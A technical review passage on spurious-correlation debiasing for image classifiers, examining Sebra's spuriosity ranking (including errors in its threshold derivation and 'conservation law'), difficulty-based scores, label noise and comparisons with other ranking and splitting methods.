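Sebra's weights already appear in generalized cross-entropy, the loss that Nam and colleagues used to bias their first network. That loss multiplies each image's influence by p^q. Sebra's weight is the same factor with q = 1/β, so its training step amounts to generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.8. Unlike the earlier method, Sebra also removes images and records when it removes each one.

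### Deriving the weight and the threshold

Kappiyath and colleagues derive both rules from one objective. For an image that is still in training, it is

v × (u × ℓ − λ) + β × (u × ln u − u).

Here ℓ = −ln p is the ordinary loss. The variable v is 1 if the image stays in training and 0 if it leaves, and λ is a setting that controls how readily images leave. Sebra minimizes the total over the network and the weight u, and maximizes it over v.

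To find the weight, set v = 1 and take the derivative with respect to u:

ℓ + β × ln u = 0, so u = exp(−ℓ/β) = p^(1/β).

Without the second term of the objective, Sebra could minimize u × ℓ by setting every weight to zero. The slope of the second term is β × ln u, which falls without limit as u approaches zero, so a weight of zero is never the best choice for an image with a finite loss.

To find the threshold, look at the part that contains v. Making it as large as possible means keeping the image if u × ℓ ≥ λ and removing it otherwise. With the weight inserted, the image stays if

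p^(1/β) × (−ln p) ≥ λ.

Kappiyath and colleagues solve this equation with the Lambert W function, the inverse of y × e^y, and obtain a single critical probability above which images leave and below which they stay. But for the values of λ that matter here, the equation has two solutions, because its left side crosses λ twice as p falls from 1. The left side starts at zero, rises to its maximum of β/e at p = e^(−β), and then falls back towards zero.

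### The second threshold in UrbanCars

With β = 1.25, a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to λ = 0.75^0.8 × 0.288 ≈ 0.23. The second solution is near p = 0.035. The table compares a literal reading of the objective with the rule that Kappiyath and colleagues state.

| p | Loss | Weight u | u × loss | Literal objective | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.10 | Rank and remove | Rank and remove |
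| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 0.17 | Rank and remove | Keep |

An image at p = 0.02 has a very large loss, but its weight is so small that the product falls below λ. Taken literally, the objective would remove it along with the images the network has learned best. In UrbanCars, this could easily happen to an urban car on a country road next to a cow, because a network that relies on both cues would assign almost all the probability to "country car". One of the least spurious images would then end up near the high-spuriosity end of the ranking.

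The published version's justification for the single threshold is that the exponential function is monotonic. That isn't enough, because both sides of the inequality p > exp(−λ/p^(1/β)) increase with p, and two increasing curves can cross more than once.

For ImageNet, the stated rule can't be derived from the objective. Kappiyath and colleagues used β = 1.42 and a threshold of 0.1, but the upper solution is always above e^(−1.42) ≈ 0.24, so no value of λ makes 0.1 the point above which images leave and below which they stay. A threshold of 0.1 is still sensible in practice, since it is a hundred times the probability of guessing correctly among 1,000 classes.

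None of this affects the algorithm as stated, which compares p with the threshold. The derivation is easy to repair by using the plain loss instead of the weighted one in the selection step. An image would then stay whenever −ln p ≥ λ. The two sides are equal only at p = e^(−λ), so any threshold is possible. A threshold of 0.75 would need λ = 0.29, and the ImageNet threshold would need λ = 2.30.

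### The "conservation law"

Kappiyath and colleagues present the weight as the consequence of a conservation law between hardness and spuriosity. Their theorem asserts that

u × ℓ + β × (u × ln u − u) = c

for every value of the loss, where c is a constant and u is the weight that minimizes the expression. Inserting that weight is a quick way to check this. Since ln u = −ℓ/β, the terms u × ℓ and β × u × ln u cancel, which leaves −β × u. This is not constant, because u depends on the loss. With β = 1.25, it is −1.15 at p = 0.9, −0.48 at p = 0.3 and −0.05 at p = 0.02.

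The proof's mistake is to integrate the equation ln u = −ℓ/β over u as though it held for all values. For each loss, it holds only at the best value of u.

Training reduces this expression. Adding β to −β × u gives β × (1 − p^(1/β)), the formula for generalized cross-entropy with q = 1/β. As the network improves on an image, p rises and the supposedly conserved quantity falls.

The algorithm works without the law. Kappiyath and colleagues present the law in their slides as the remedy for weights that all collapse to zero, but minimizing the objective already prevents this because of its second term. The weight formula is also correct, but it follows from the choice of that term rather than from a general relation between difficulty and spuriosity, so a different term would produce different weights.

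### How fine the ranking is

A class has at most one rank per epoch, and only u orders the images within a rank. Kappiyath and colleagues describe u as proportional to an image's spuriosity. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of spuriosity as a fraction of attributes, because that fraction never changes, whereas u changes throughout training. For the same image, u rises from 0.38 to 0.92 when p rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

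The range of u within a rank is also narrow. Every image that leaves at a threshold of 0.75 has a p between 0.75 and 1, so its u is between 0.79 and 1. Two images at 0.97 and 0.98 could easily swap places if the network were retrained from a different random start. The published pseudocode assigns only the epoch number and has no step for breaking ties.

### How good the rankings are

Kappiyath and colleagues compared Sebra with three other ways of ordering the images. One was random. Another ranked each image by the first epoch in which an ordinary ERM network gave its correct class a probability above a fixed threshold. The third was Wang and colleagues' human-assisted ranking, based on neural features.

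For UrbanCars and the smiling task on CelebA, they used Kendall's tau to measure how well a ranking agreed with their four-tier reference order. For BAR, which has no labels for the cues, they introduced *performance disparity*, the test accuracy of a model trained on images from the low-spuriosity end of the ranking minus that of a model trained on images from the high-spuriosity end. A high value suggests that the ranking put the images with the strongest cues at the correct end.

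| Ranking | Tau, UrbanCars | Tau, CelebA | Performance disparity, BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 points |
| ERM | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.55 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.38 | 28.88 points |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 | 32.32 points |

Sebra did best on both measures. Its tau on UrbanCars is more than twice that of the human-assisted ranking, but on BAR Sebra leads that ranking by only 3.4 points.

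Ties could explain much of the difference. If the comparison covered the full UrbanCars training set, where 18.1% of image pairs belong to different tiers, tau could not exceed

√(18.1% / share of pairs that the ranking separates).

A score of 0.85 would then be possible only if Sebra separated at most 25% of the pairs, so at least three quarters of the images must have had the same rank. The CelebA groups have the same proportions, so a score of 0.69 means that at least 62% of the faces shared a rank. If the human-assisted ranking had no ties, it would be close to its limit of 0.43 on both datasets.

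If Kappiyath and colleagues calculated tau this way, the 0.85 describes a few large sets of images and doesn't reflect the finer order by u. If they instead compared equal numbers of images from each tier, a ranking without ties could reach at most 0.87, so Sebra's 0.85 would be nearly perfect and the human-assisted ranking would be much worse. They don't state which images they compared or how many shared each rank.

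Either way, tau can't measure the order within a tier, so it is unknown whether Sebra ranks a car with a whole skyline behind it before one with a single building behind it.

Performance disparity doesn't need a reference order, and ties affect it much less. But it compares only the two ends of the ranking, so it can't show whether the middle is right. It could also be high for reasons other than the cue. For instance, images at the low-spuriosity end might be more varied and so better training data in general.

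Kappiyath and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the human-assisted ranking to the small number of features that people inspected. The five inspected in UrbanCars responded to things such as pointy structures and stone buildings, which are only parts of a city background. The researchers expect that inspecting more features would improve the ranking but require more human work. Sebra avoids this problem because it doesn't have to divide the background into named parts.

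### Which component matters

Kappiyath and colleagues tested the two components of Sebra on UrbanCars:

| Version | Removes learned images | Weights images by u | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 0.12 |
| Removal only | Yes | No | 0.79 |
| Sebra | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |

Removing learned images accounts for almost all of the improvement. The weights add 0.06, but the reliability of that gain is hard to judge without knowing how much tau varies between runs. Some of the increase from 0.12 to 0.79 could again be due to ties, if removal led more images to share a rank.

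The comparison lacks a version that uses weights but omits the removal step. Such a version would train a network with generalized cross-entropy and rank images by the epoch in which the network learns them. Deliberately biased networks of this kind already existed, so this version would show how much Sebra's removal step adds to them.

A correct split by background alone would score 0.72 on the full training set, so if the comparison covered all the images, removal captured more than the background. If the comparison used equal numbers from each tier, such a split would score 0.82, slightly better than removal alone.

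### The advice on β

Smaller values of β make the weights steeper. In another test on UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues found that tau decreased almost linearly as β increased from 1 to 5. This fits the result for removal alone, because all weights approach 1 as β becomes very large.

They conclude that the best β appears to lie between 0 and 1, which would reduce the computation needed to find a good setting. But the plotted values start at 1, and the values they used were 1.25 for UrbanCars and CelebA and 1.42 for BAR and ImageNet, all outside the recommended range. The conflict remains in the published version. They may have meant the range for the exponent 1/β, since the exponents they used, 0.8 and about 0.7, fall within it. However, smaller values of β do better in the plot, and a smaller β means a larger exponent.

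The trend can't continue as β approaches zero. An image at p = 0.05 would have a weight of 0.0025 with β = 0.5, and about one ten-trillionth with β = 0.1. The network would then learn almost nothing from the images it still gets wrong, and they might never pass the threshold. Someone applying Sebra to a new dataset would do better to start near the values that worked than to follow the written advice.

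### Supervision that the ranking step doesn't show

Kappiyath and colleagues describe Sebra as unsupervised, and its ranking algorithm does use only images and class labels. But they chose the settings for UrbanCars and CelebA on a small validation set with labels for the spurious cues, so tuning the method this way requires someone to identify the cues and label some images first. They state that all the methods in their comparison had such a validation set.

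The tuning matters for the claim that Sebra, without human supervision, does better than a human-assisted ranking. On UrbanCars and CelebA, where Sebra's lead in tau was large, both methods drew on human knowledge of the cues, though at different stages. On BAR, Kappiyath and colleagues used no cue labels and set aside a random 20% of the training set for validation, so the performance disparity of 32.32 points there is clearer evidence that Sebra can work without such labels.

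The labels' contribution on the other datasets is unclear. Alavi ran Sebra on UrbanCars without them and kept the model from the last epoch. Worst-group accuracy after debiasing was 60.3%, varying by 12.5 points over three runs, while Kappiyath and colleagues report 73.8%. Part of this difference must have another cause, because ERM also did worse in Alavi's setup, at 20.0% instead of 33.2%.

### Cost

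On UrbanCars, the ranking step took 5 minutes on one graphics card, while ordinary ERM training took 32 minutes. It is fast because the formula for u requires no extra optimization and each epoch gets shorter as images are removed. The contrastive training that follows took 52 minutes, so the whole method took 57 minutes, or 1.8 times as long as ERM.

These times don't include the search for good settings. Besides the learning rate, the ranking step has β, the threshold and the maximum number of epochs, and the contrastive step adds two more settings. Comparing 20 combinations by the accuracy of the final classifier would take 19 hours. Tuning the ranking step alone would be much faster, but it would require a way to recognize a good ranking, such as Kendall's tau with cue labels. Kappiyath and colleagues leave measures of ranking quality that need no labels to future work.

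### Two scores instead of one

Fazla and Hashemi also use the course of training, but they give each image separate scores for its spurious and core features. Their first network is deliberately biased. After each epoch, it gives every image the weight

exp(−loss / median loss).

This weight has the same form as Sebra's, exp(−loss/β), but uses the median loss in place of the fixed β. Late in training, if the median loss has fallen to 0.01, an image with a loss of 1 gets practically no weight, whereas Sebra would give it a weight of 0.45. Fazla and Hashemi's network therefore keeps training mainly on the easiest images, while Sebra removes those images and moves on to harder ones. Their method is meant to produce a network that has learned only the spurious cue, and it has no step that would reveal a second cue once the first is learned.

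They then freeze this network and train a second one with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its outputs. Suppose the first network gives a cow on grass a probability of 0.95 of being a cow. The correct class then starts with an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the second network has little left to learn from the image. If the first network gives a cow on sand a probability of 0.05, the correct class starts with a disadvantage of the same size, which the second network can overcome only by recognizing the cow.

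Each image gets a score from each of the two networks, equal to its average loss over all epochs. A high score from the first network means low spuriosity, and a high score from the second means the core features are hard to learn. Averaging gives a continuous score with few ties, unlike Sebra's epoch numbers.

Nevertheless, Fazla and Hashemi use the spurious score mainly for a two-way split. A clustering algorithm divides the images by their losses under the first network, giving more influence to images with a high spurious score. The low-spuriosity set goes into a smaller training set first. Images from the other set then fill the remaining places, ranked by how difficult their core features are rather than by their spurious cues.

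Fazla and Hashemi tested their two scores by training networks on Waterbirds images that showed only the bird or only the background, then comparing the resulting losses with the scores. For the 100 images with the hardest core features, the cosine similarity between the core score and the bird-only loss was 0.918. They consider the two nearly identical, but the cosine similarity between lists of positive numbers can be high even when their orders differ. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a similarity of 0.71, although their orders are opposite. A rank correlation would have been a better test of whether the score puts the images in the right order.

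### What each ranking method needs

Fazla and Hashemi list their method as needing no group labels, even for validation. The table shows what it and the other ranking methods require for the ranking itself. Any debiasing that follows may have further requirements.

| Method | Human judgement | Auxiliary models | Validation data with cue labels | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five features per class, each judged by five people in the original study | Adversarially trained network | None | Adversarial training, or minutes for a new last layer on existing features, then one pass over the images |
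| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | None | Pretrained object detector | None | One detector search per image |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Choice of detector, with some checking of its results | Language model and pretrained object detector | None | A detector search for each candidate cue |
| Sebra | None during ranking | A ranking network trained on the same data | Used for UrbanCars and CelebA but not for BAR | 5 minutes on UrbanCars, against 32 for ERM, plus tuning |
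| Fazla and Hashemi | None | Two networks trained on the same data | None | Two training runs, one after the other |

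## Whether difficult samples are the less spurious ones

Just Train Twice, Sebra and the scores of Fazla and Hashemi all infer the cue from how easily a network learns each sample. They need no list of cues, but they work only if samples with the cue are easier to learn than samples without it.

### What the assumption requires

Kappiyath and colleagues make the strong assumption that the harder a sample is to learn, the lower its spuriosity, and vice versa. Taken literally, this conflicts with their definition of spuriosity as a fraction of cues, because all 7,220 UrbanCars images with both usual cues would have to be equally hard to learn.

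Most methods need less than this. A two-way split only needs most bias-conflicting samples to be harder than most bias-aligned ones. A ranking also needs samples with one cue to fall between those with two and those with none in difficulty. For the ranking to reflect the amount of a cue, difficulty must fall steadily as the amount rises.

To support the assumption, Kappiyath and colleagues trained an ERM network on UrbanCars and plotted the training loss separately for images with and without spurious cues. The loss fell quickly for the images with cues and much more slowly for the others. These curves can justify splitting the images into two groups, but they don't show where images with a single cue belong or how much the losses of individual images overlap between groups. The overlap may be large, since ranking the images by when ERM learned them gave a Kendall's tau of only 0.12.

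Kappiyath and colleagues acknowledge that ERM departs from the assumption as training proceeds. They attribute this partly to high-spuriosity samples slowing down the learning of the others.

### Why a simple cue comes first

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this slowdown with artificial data, which let them control how hard each feature was to learn. Every sample is a string of +1s and −1s. One part of the string, the core feature, determines the label. Another part, the cue, agrees with the label with probability λ, and the rest is irrelevant. In one version, each feature is a *parity*, the product of all the numbers in its part. Longer products are much harder to learn.

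At the start of training, the signal a network gets from a parity shrinks exponentially with the length of the product. The cue's signal is also multiplied by 2λ − 1, because the cue is not always right. The network therefore learns a short cue first unless λ is close to 1/2.

Once the network has learned the cue, it learns the core feature more slowly. Suppose it relies on the cue alone and gives the class that the cue suggests a probability of λ. Under the ordinary loss, a bias-aligned sample then pushes the network towards the correct class with a strength of 1 − λ, and a bias-conflicting sample with a strength of λ. Since a fraction λ of the samples is bias-aligned, the average push is

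λ × (1 − λ) + (1 − λ) × λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without the cue, the network would start at a probability of 0.5 and the push would be 0.5. The cue therefore multiplies the initial speed of learning the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95, the strength of the cue in Waterbirds, and 0.04 at λ = 0.99.

This supports the assumption well where the cue is simple and common. The network can fit the bias-aligned samples with the cue, but it can't fit the bias-conflicting ones until it learns the core feature, which takes longer when the cue is stronger. Even at λ = 0.99, though, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

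### When the cue is not much easier

Qiu and colleagues also tested *staircase* functions, which they consider closer to real data than parities. A network learns these functions in steps, each making the next one easier. In these tests, the network learned the cue and the core feature at the same time, so it had no early phase of relying on the cue alone.

They then checked whether Just Train Twice and a similar method, SPARE, could use an early model to find the bias-conflicting samples. They measured the overlap between the inferred set and the true set as the number of samples in both divided by the number in at least one. Both methods found the bias-conflicting samples well on the parity data, but the overlap never reached 0.5 on the staircase data or on a difficult set of images that each combine two pictures. Giving the inferred samples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

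Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks are biased, because their spurious cues are much simpler than the core features. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work where the cue is about as hard to learn as the class.

A cue can also lower accuracy when it is too weak to affect how difficult samples are. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA, using a training set in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. This considerably lowered the network's accuracy on women with glasses. But they could not identify the men with glasses from the network's accuracy early in training, even when half the men wore them.

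They found the same in CIFAR-10, where they drew a line through randomly chosen images of one class. When the line was a much stronger signal than the core feature, almost all the images with the line were in the easier half of the training set. When it was only slightly stronger, the images with the line were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty. The weaker line still led the network to misclassify 13.8% of another class's test images that had the line, compared with 58.0% for the stronger line.

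### How well difficulty scores find bias-conflicting samples

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five common sample scores. They sorted each training set by each score and calculated the *average precision*, which is high if the bias-conflicting samples come first. A random order gives a value roughly equal to the share of bias-conflicting samples in the dataset. The table shows some results for two of the scores: the number of times a network learns a sample and then forgets it, and the sample's distance from the centre of its class in a pretrained network's representation. MetaShift consists of photographs with background cues, and CivilComments of online comments.

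| Dataset | Random order | Times forgotten | Distance from class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 23.9% | – |
| UrbanCars, object cue only | 5.0% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| MetaShift | 30.4% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| CivilComments | 38.2% | – | 37.3% |

Distance from the class centre was nearly useless on these three datasets. Two other scores based on a network's predictions did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in this test. One of them is EL2N, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label.

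Even EL2N missed many bias-conflicting images. In the UrbanCars version with only the object cue, the ratio B defined earlier was 1.54 among the hardest tenth of images and 1.92 in a random tenth. If both types of object were about equally common in the hardest tenth, roughly 23% of its images were bias-conflicting. A perfect difficulty score would have raised this to 50%, since 5% of the training set is bias-conflicting. By this estimate, EL2N placed nearly half of the bias-conflicting images in the hardest tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

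Training on difficult samples did not always help. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 40% by EL2N gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 30.2% for the easiest 40%. For hair colour on CelebA, the hardest 40% gave 38.3% and the easiest 79.0%. These accuracies also depend on how useful the images are for training, so they are not a pure test of the ranking. Even so, training on the hardest CelebA images was worse than training on a random selection, which gave 58.9%.

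### Wrong labels and outliers

A network learns a mislabelled image late because the label is wrong, even if the image's surroundings are typical. When Kappiyath and colleagues applied Sebra to Living17, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, they found mislabelled images and outliers at the low-spuriosity end. They present this as another use for the ranking, since it makes such images easier to find and remove. They show selected examples but don't count how many wrong labels Sebra found or missed.

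Wrong labels are a problem for debiasing because methods emphasize the low-spuriosity end. Suppose 1% of the labels in UrbanCars were wrong, or 80 of 8,000. About 72 of these images would have both usual cues of their true class. An urban car on a city street next to a fire hydrant, if mislabelled "country car", has neither of the cues common among country cars, so by definition it belongs at the low-spuriosity end, even though it isn't a country car. These 72 images would greatly outnumber the 20 genuine ones with neither usual cue, so giving this group more weight would mostly teach the network wrong answers.

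Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. As the share of wrong labels grew, Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST became worse than ordinary training. Removing the wrong labels first is also risky. In one test, existing cleaning methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also discarded valuable bias-conflicting samples, which, like mislabeled samples, are hard to learn.

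Ahn and Yun's solution is a score that ignores the label. They train a biased model mainly on samples that appear to be bias-aligned and correctly labelled, then calculate the *entropy* of its prediction for each image:

H = −(sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all classes c).

Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure. These made-up numbers show the difference from a loss-based score:

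| Picture | Label | Probability of "cow" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cow on grass | Camel (wrong) | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Cow on sand | Cow | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The mislabelled picture has the highest loss of the three, but only the cow on sand has high entropy. Sampling images in proportion to their entropy and then applying a method that tolerates wrong labels raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8% on a version of Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images and 10% wrong labels, and from 54.4% to 62.3% on BAR with wrong labels.

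However, entropy works only if the biased model is unsure about the bias-conflicting images. If the model were 98% confident that the cow on sand was a camel, the entropy would again be 0.10.

A cruder remedy is to leave out the very hardest samples. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on subsets of difficult images that made up 2% or 5% of Waterbirds and of UrbanCars with the object cue. Excluding the hardest 3% of samples before choosing the subset improved worst-group accuracy where selecting the hardest images had failed badly.

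### Classes of different sizes

Kappiyath and colleagues warn that class imbalance could make Sebra's ranking collapse, and Waterbirds shows how this might happen. About 77% of its training images show landbirds. A network that had learned only this proportion could give every image a 0.77 probability of being a landbird. With the threshold of 0.75 that Kappiyath and colleagues used for UrbanCars, all landbirds would leave training in the same epoch, including the 184 on water. Only waterbirds would remain, and the network could fit them by always predicting "waterbird". The network would have learned nothing about birds or backgrounds, and neither class would have a meaningful ranking.

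Giving each class the same total weight would counteract this at the start. Fazla and Hashemi weight the classes equally throughout the training of their second network, which scores the core features. Their first network, which scores the cue, starts with equal class weights but switches to weights based on the loss after the first epoch. In Sebra, equal weights at the start might not be enough, because the remaining training set changes after every epoch and the weights would have to change with it.

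### Images that are hard because the object is hard

An image can have high spuriosity and still be difficult, for example if tall grass half hides the cow. Such images have a large effect for their number. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiments, the line through 100 CIFAR-10 images made the network rely heavily on that cue only if the core features of those images were hard to recognize. When the core features were easy to recognize, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

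The same was true of images of men with glasses in CelebA. Removing the 10% that were hardest to learn greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97%, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

The men whose removal helped all had the cue, but a ranking by difficulty would tend to put them near the low-spuriosity end. Retraining on that end would keep the images from which the network learns the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim's pruning method instead discards the hardest samples of each class, without using cue labels. It reduced reliance on glasses in the CelebA task and, on Hard ImageNet, the share of dog sleds that the network mistook for skis, which often appear in similar snowy scenes.

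When the cue is strong, this kind of pruning would mainly discard the bias-conflicting samples. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels and remove hard samples only from the groups with the usual cue. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.9% and 75.9%, compared with 74.8% and 65.9% for ERM. Whether to emphasize or discard the hardest samples thus depends on the cue's strength, which someone without cue labels may not know.

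### Cues that belong to another class

The relationship between spuriosity and difficulty is reversed in the roughly 56 ImageNet classes, such as car wheels, where Wang and colleagues found negative spurious gaps.

Wang and colleagues call the cause *spurious feature collision*, in which the cue is more strongly associated with another class. Suppose 80% of 1,300 car wheel images show the body of a car, and ten classes of cars have 1,300 images each, all showing the body. Then 1,040 images with a car body are labeled "car wheel" and 13,000 are labeled as a type of car. Only 7% of the images with a car body are therefore labeled "car wheel", even though most car wheel images show one. A network that relies on the body will predict a type of car.

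Many of these images contain both objects. Wang and colleagues checked this with a newer set of labels that lists every class visible in each ImageNet validation image. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones and an average of 14% for all validation images. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the fact that ImageNet gives each image only one label, since a classifier that answers "sports car" for a picture of a sports car and its wheels is not really wrong.

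These gaps come from fully trained classifiers and don't show the order in which they learned the images. But if a network is late to learn the images it tends to misclassify, a ranking by difficulty would put the wheels with the most prominent car bodies at the low-spuriosity end. Emphasizing that end would then add more of the cue, which may be one reason tuning classifiers on their own errors failed to close the spurious gap on ImageNet.

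### Separating the two sources of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi argue that common sample scores mostly track the cue. They prove that, early in training, the loss depends on whether the cue agrees with the label, no matter how strong the core feature is. Any score that rises with the loss, such as EL2N or the average loss over training, would then also reflect the cue. But the theorem covers only this early period, so it does not prove that the cue dominates a score collected over all of training.

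This is why they score the cue and the core feature separately. After selecting the low-spuriosity images, they use the core score to choose among the others. For larger subsets, they take the images with the easiest core features, in line with Mulchandani and Kim's finding that models learn the shortcut from the hard ones. For small subsets, they draw from all levels of core difficulty to keep the images varied.

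They compared this with other ways of choosing 10% of the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training with equal class weights:

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars, background cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
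| 10% with balanced groups, using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen with the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Selecting samples with the two scores worked better than training on the full dataset on all four tasks, and about as well as using group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The scores had their largest lead over group labels on the coloured digits, but the result with group labels varied by 13.8 points over three runs on that task. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% with all images to 92.8%. Only the final model trains on less data, because the two scoring networks first have to train on the whole dataset.

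The EL2N results only partly support the claim about common scores. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest tenth worked almost as well as training on the subset chosen with two scores, as one would expect if EL2N mainly tracked the background. On UrbanCars, a classifier trained on the hardest tenth had an average accuracy of 56.6%, little better than guessing. If about 5% of the images are bias-conflicting, a score that tracked only the background would have put all of them in that tenth and made it nearly balanced. EL2N probably also selected cars that were hard to recognize regardless of their background.

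The two-score method still depends on the difficulty assumption, because its first network is supposed to learn only the cue, and that requires the cue to be easier to learn than the core feature. On data like the staircase functions, that network could learn both at once, leaving the second network no clear signal to separate.

### What images and labels alone can't determine

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can tell core features from spurious ones using only inputs and labels, unless it makes a further assumption. Their example has a binary label and two binary features, the shape of a digit and its colour. The shape matches the label in 75% of the samples and the colour in 85%, independently of each other. Two different situations produce exactly these data:

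- The shape is the core feature and always matches the label 75% of the time. The colour is spurious, and matches it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- The colour is the core feature and always matches the label 85% of the time. The shape is spurious, and matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

If nobody records which half each sample came from, the two datasets are statistically identical. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, for any such dataset, a different choice of core and spurious features could have produced the same inputs and labels.

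They also trained networks in both situations, then tested them on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses a biased model to divide the data into artificial environments. Invariant risk minimization is a method for finding features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, and here they gave it the true division into halves.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
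|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with the true halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did well when shape was the core feature but failed when colour was. ERM and Learning from Failure did the opposite. Only the method with extra information worked in both situations.

The same limit applies to rankings. An algorithm that receives only images and labels cannot determine which of the two situations is true, so its ranking can be right in at most one of them. Kappiyath and colleagues cite the theorem as the reason Sebra needs its difficulty assumption. "Without supervision" can therefore mean only that nobody labels the cues, since the cues cannot be identified from the data alone. If colour were the core feature and also the easier one to learn, Sebra would be likely to treat it as the cue, and debiasing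 would teach the network to ignore the feature it should use.

Other ranking methods get the missing information from people or pretrained models, and Sebra got some from validation labels on UrbanCars and CelebA. Lin and colleagues suggest using details that are often easy to obtain, such as when or where someone recorded each sample. These details help only if the spurious cue's relationship with the label varies with them while the core feature's relationship with the label stays the same.

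## Experiments that compare rankings with splits

A finer ranking is useful only if it improves the classifier. Researchers have trained with rankings in two ways. Wang and colleagues retrain a network's last layer on the images ranked lowest in spuriosity. Kappiyath and colleagues keep the whole training set and use the ranks to choose pairs of images for contrastive learning.

### Low-spuriosity images versus errors

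The most direct test is an ImageNet experiment by Wang and colleagues. They took five pretrained networks, a mix of ResNets and vision transformers, and continued training only the final layer. The training data were 100 images from each of the 357 classes with known spurious features. They chose these images in three ways:

- the 100 images with the lowest spuriosity, out of about 1,300 in the class
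- 100 random images
- 100 images that the network had misclassified, topped up with random correctly classified ones if there were too few errors

Tuning on low-spuriosity images reduced the spurious gap by 10 to 20 percentage points, to below 5 points, and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on random images did not close the gap. Tuning on misclassified images worked slightly better than tuning on random images but far worse than tuning on low-spuriosity ones, and it also lowered overall accuracy much more. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because networks misclassify images for many reasons, including wrong labels.

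This favours the ranking, but crowdworkers had judged which features were spurious before the images were ranked, whereas the errors involved no human judgement. The experiment therefore compares selection with and without human help as much as it compares a ranking with a split. It also does not test whether an image's exact position in the ranking matters. Comparing the 100 lowest-ranked images with 100 random ones from the lower half would have tested this.

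The measure also favours the ranking, because the same neural features selected the training images and defined the two ends of the validation set, and tuning stopped once the gap fell below 5 points. Error tuning may have reduced reliance on other cues, which this gap does not measure. If error tuning had the same stopping rule, it never reached the target and so trained for longer, which could explain some of its loss of accuracy.

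Tuning narrowed the gap partly by making the networks much worse on high-spuriosity images, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that accuracy on low-spuriosity images rose by 10 to 20 points. The gap is also an average over 357 classes, some of them with negative gaps, so it can be near zero when large positive and negative gaps cancel out.

Error tuning only roughly approximates Just Train Twice. Wang and colleagues used the errors of fully trained networks rather than those of an early model, retrained only the last layer, and left out most of the correctly classified images. If a network classified 95% of a class correctly, it would make only 65 errors, and the other 35 of the 100 tuning images would be random. The experiment shows that errors make a poor small tuning set on ImageNet, but it doesn't show how well Just Train Twice would have done.

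### Pairs from predictions and pairs from ranks

In contrastive learning, each image in turn serves as an *anchor*. Training pulls its representation towards those of its *positives* and away from those of its *negatives*. With one of each, the loss is

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ)) ).

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative, and τ is a temperature. Kappiyath and colleagues used τ = 0.05 for UrbanCars. At that value, the loss is 2.13 if s⁺ is 0.8 and s⁻ is 0.9, but only 0.13 if the two are swapped. The network is trained on this loss and the ordinary classification loss at the same time.

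Correct-N-Contrast, the method of Zhang and colleagues, chooses pairs using the predictions of a first model. They train this model with ERM, using early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights so that it does not memorize the exceptions. Sebra uses its ranks instead:

| Method | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction |
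| Sebra | Same class, lower spuriosity | Same class, same rank |

If the first model relies on the ground, Correct-N-Contrast pairs images as in the earlier example, moving the representation of a cow on grass towards that of a cow on sand and away from that of a camel on grass.

When there are two classes, Correct-N-Contrast splits each one into samples that were predicted correctly and samples that were not. This makes it the natural method to compare with Sebra. Kappiyath and colleagues cite it as the precedent for their contrastive step but did not include it in their comparison.

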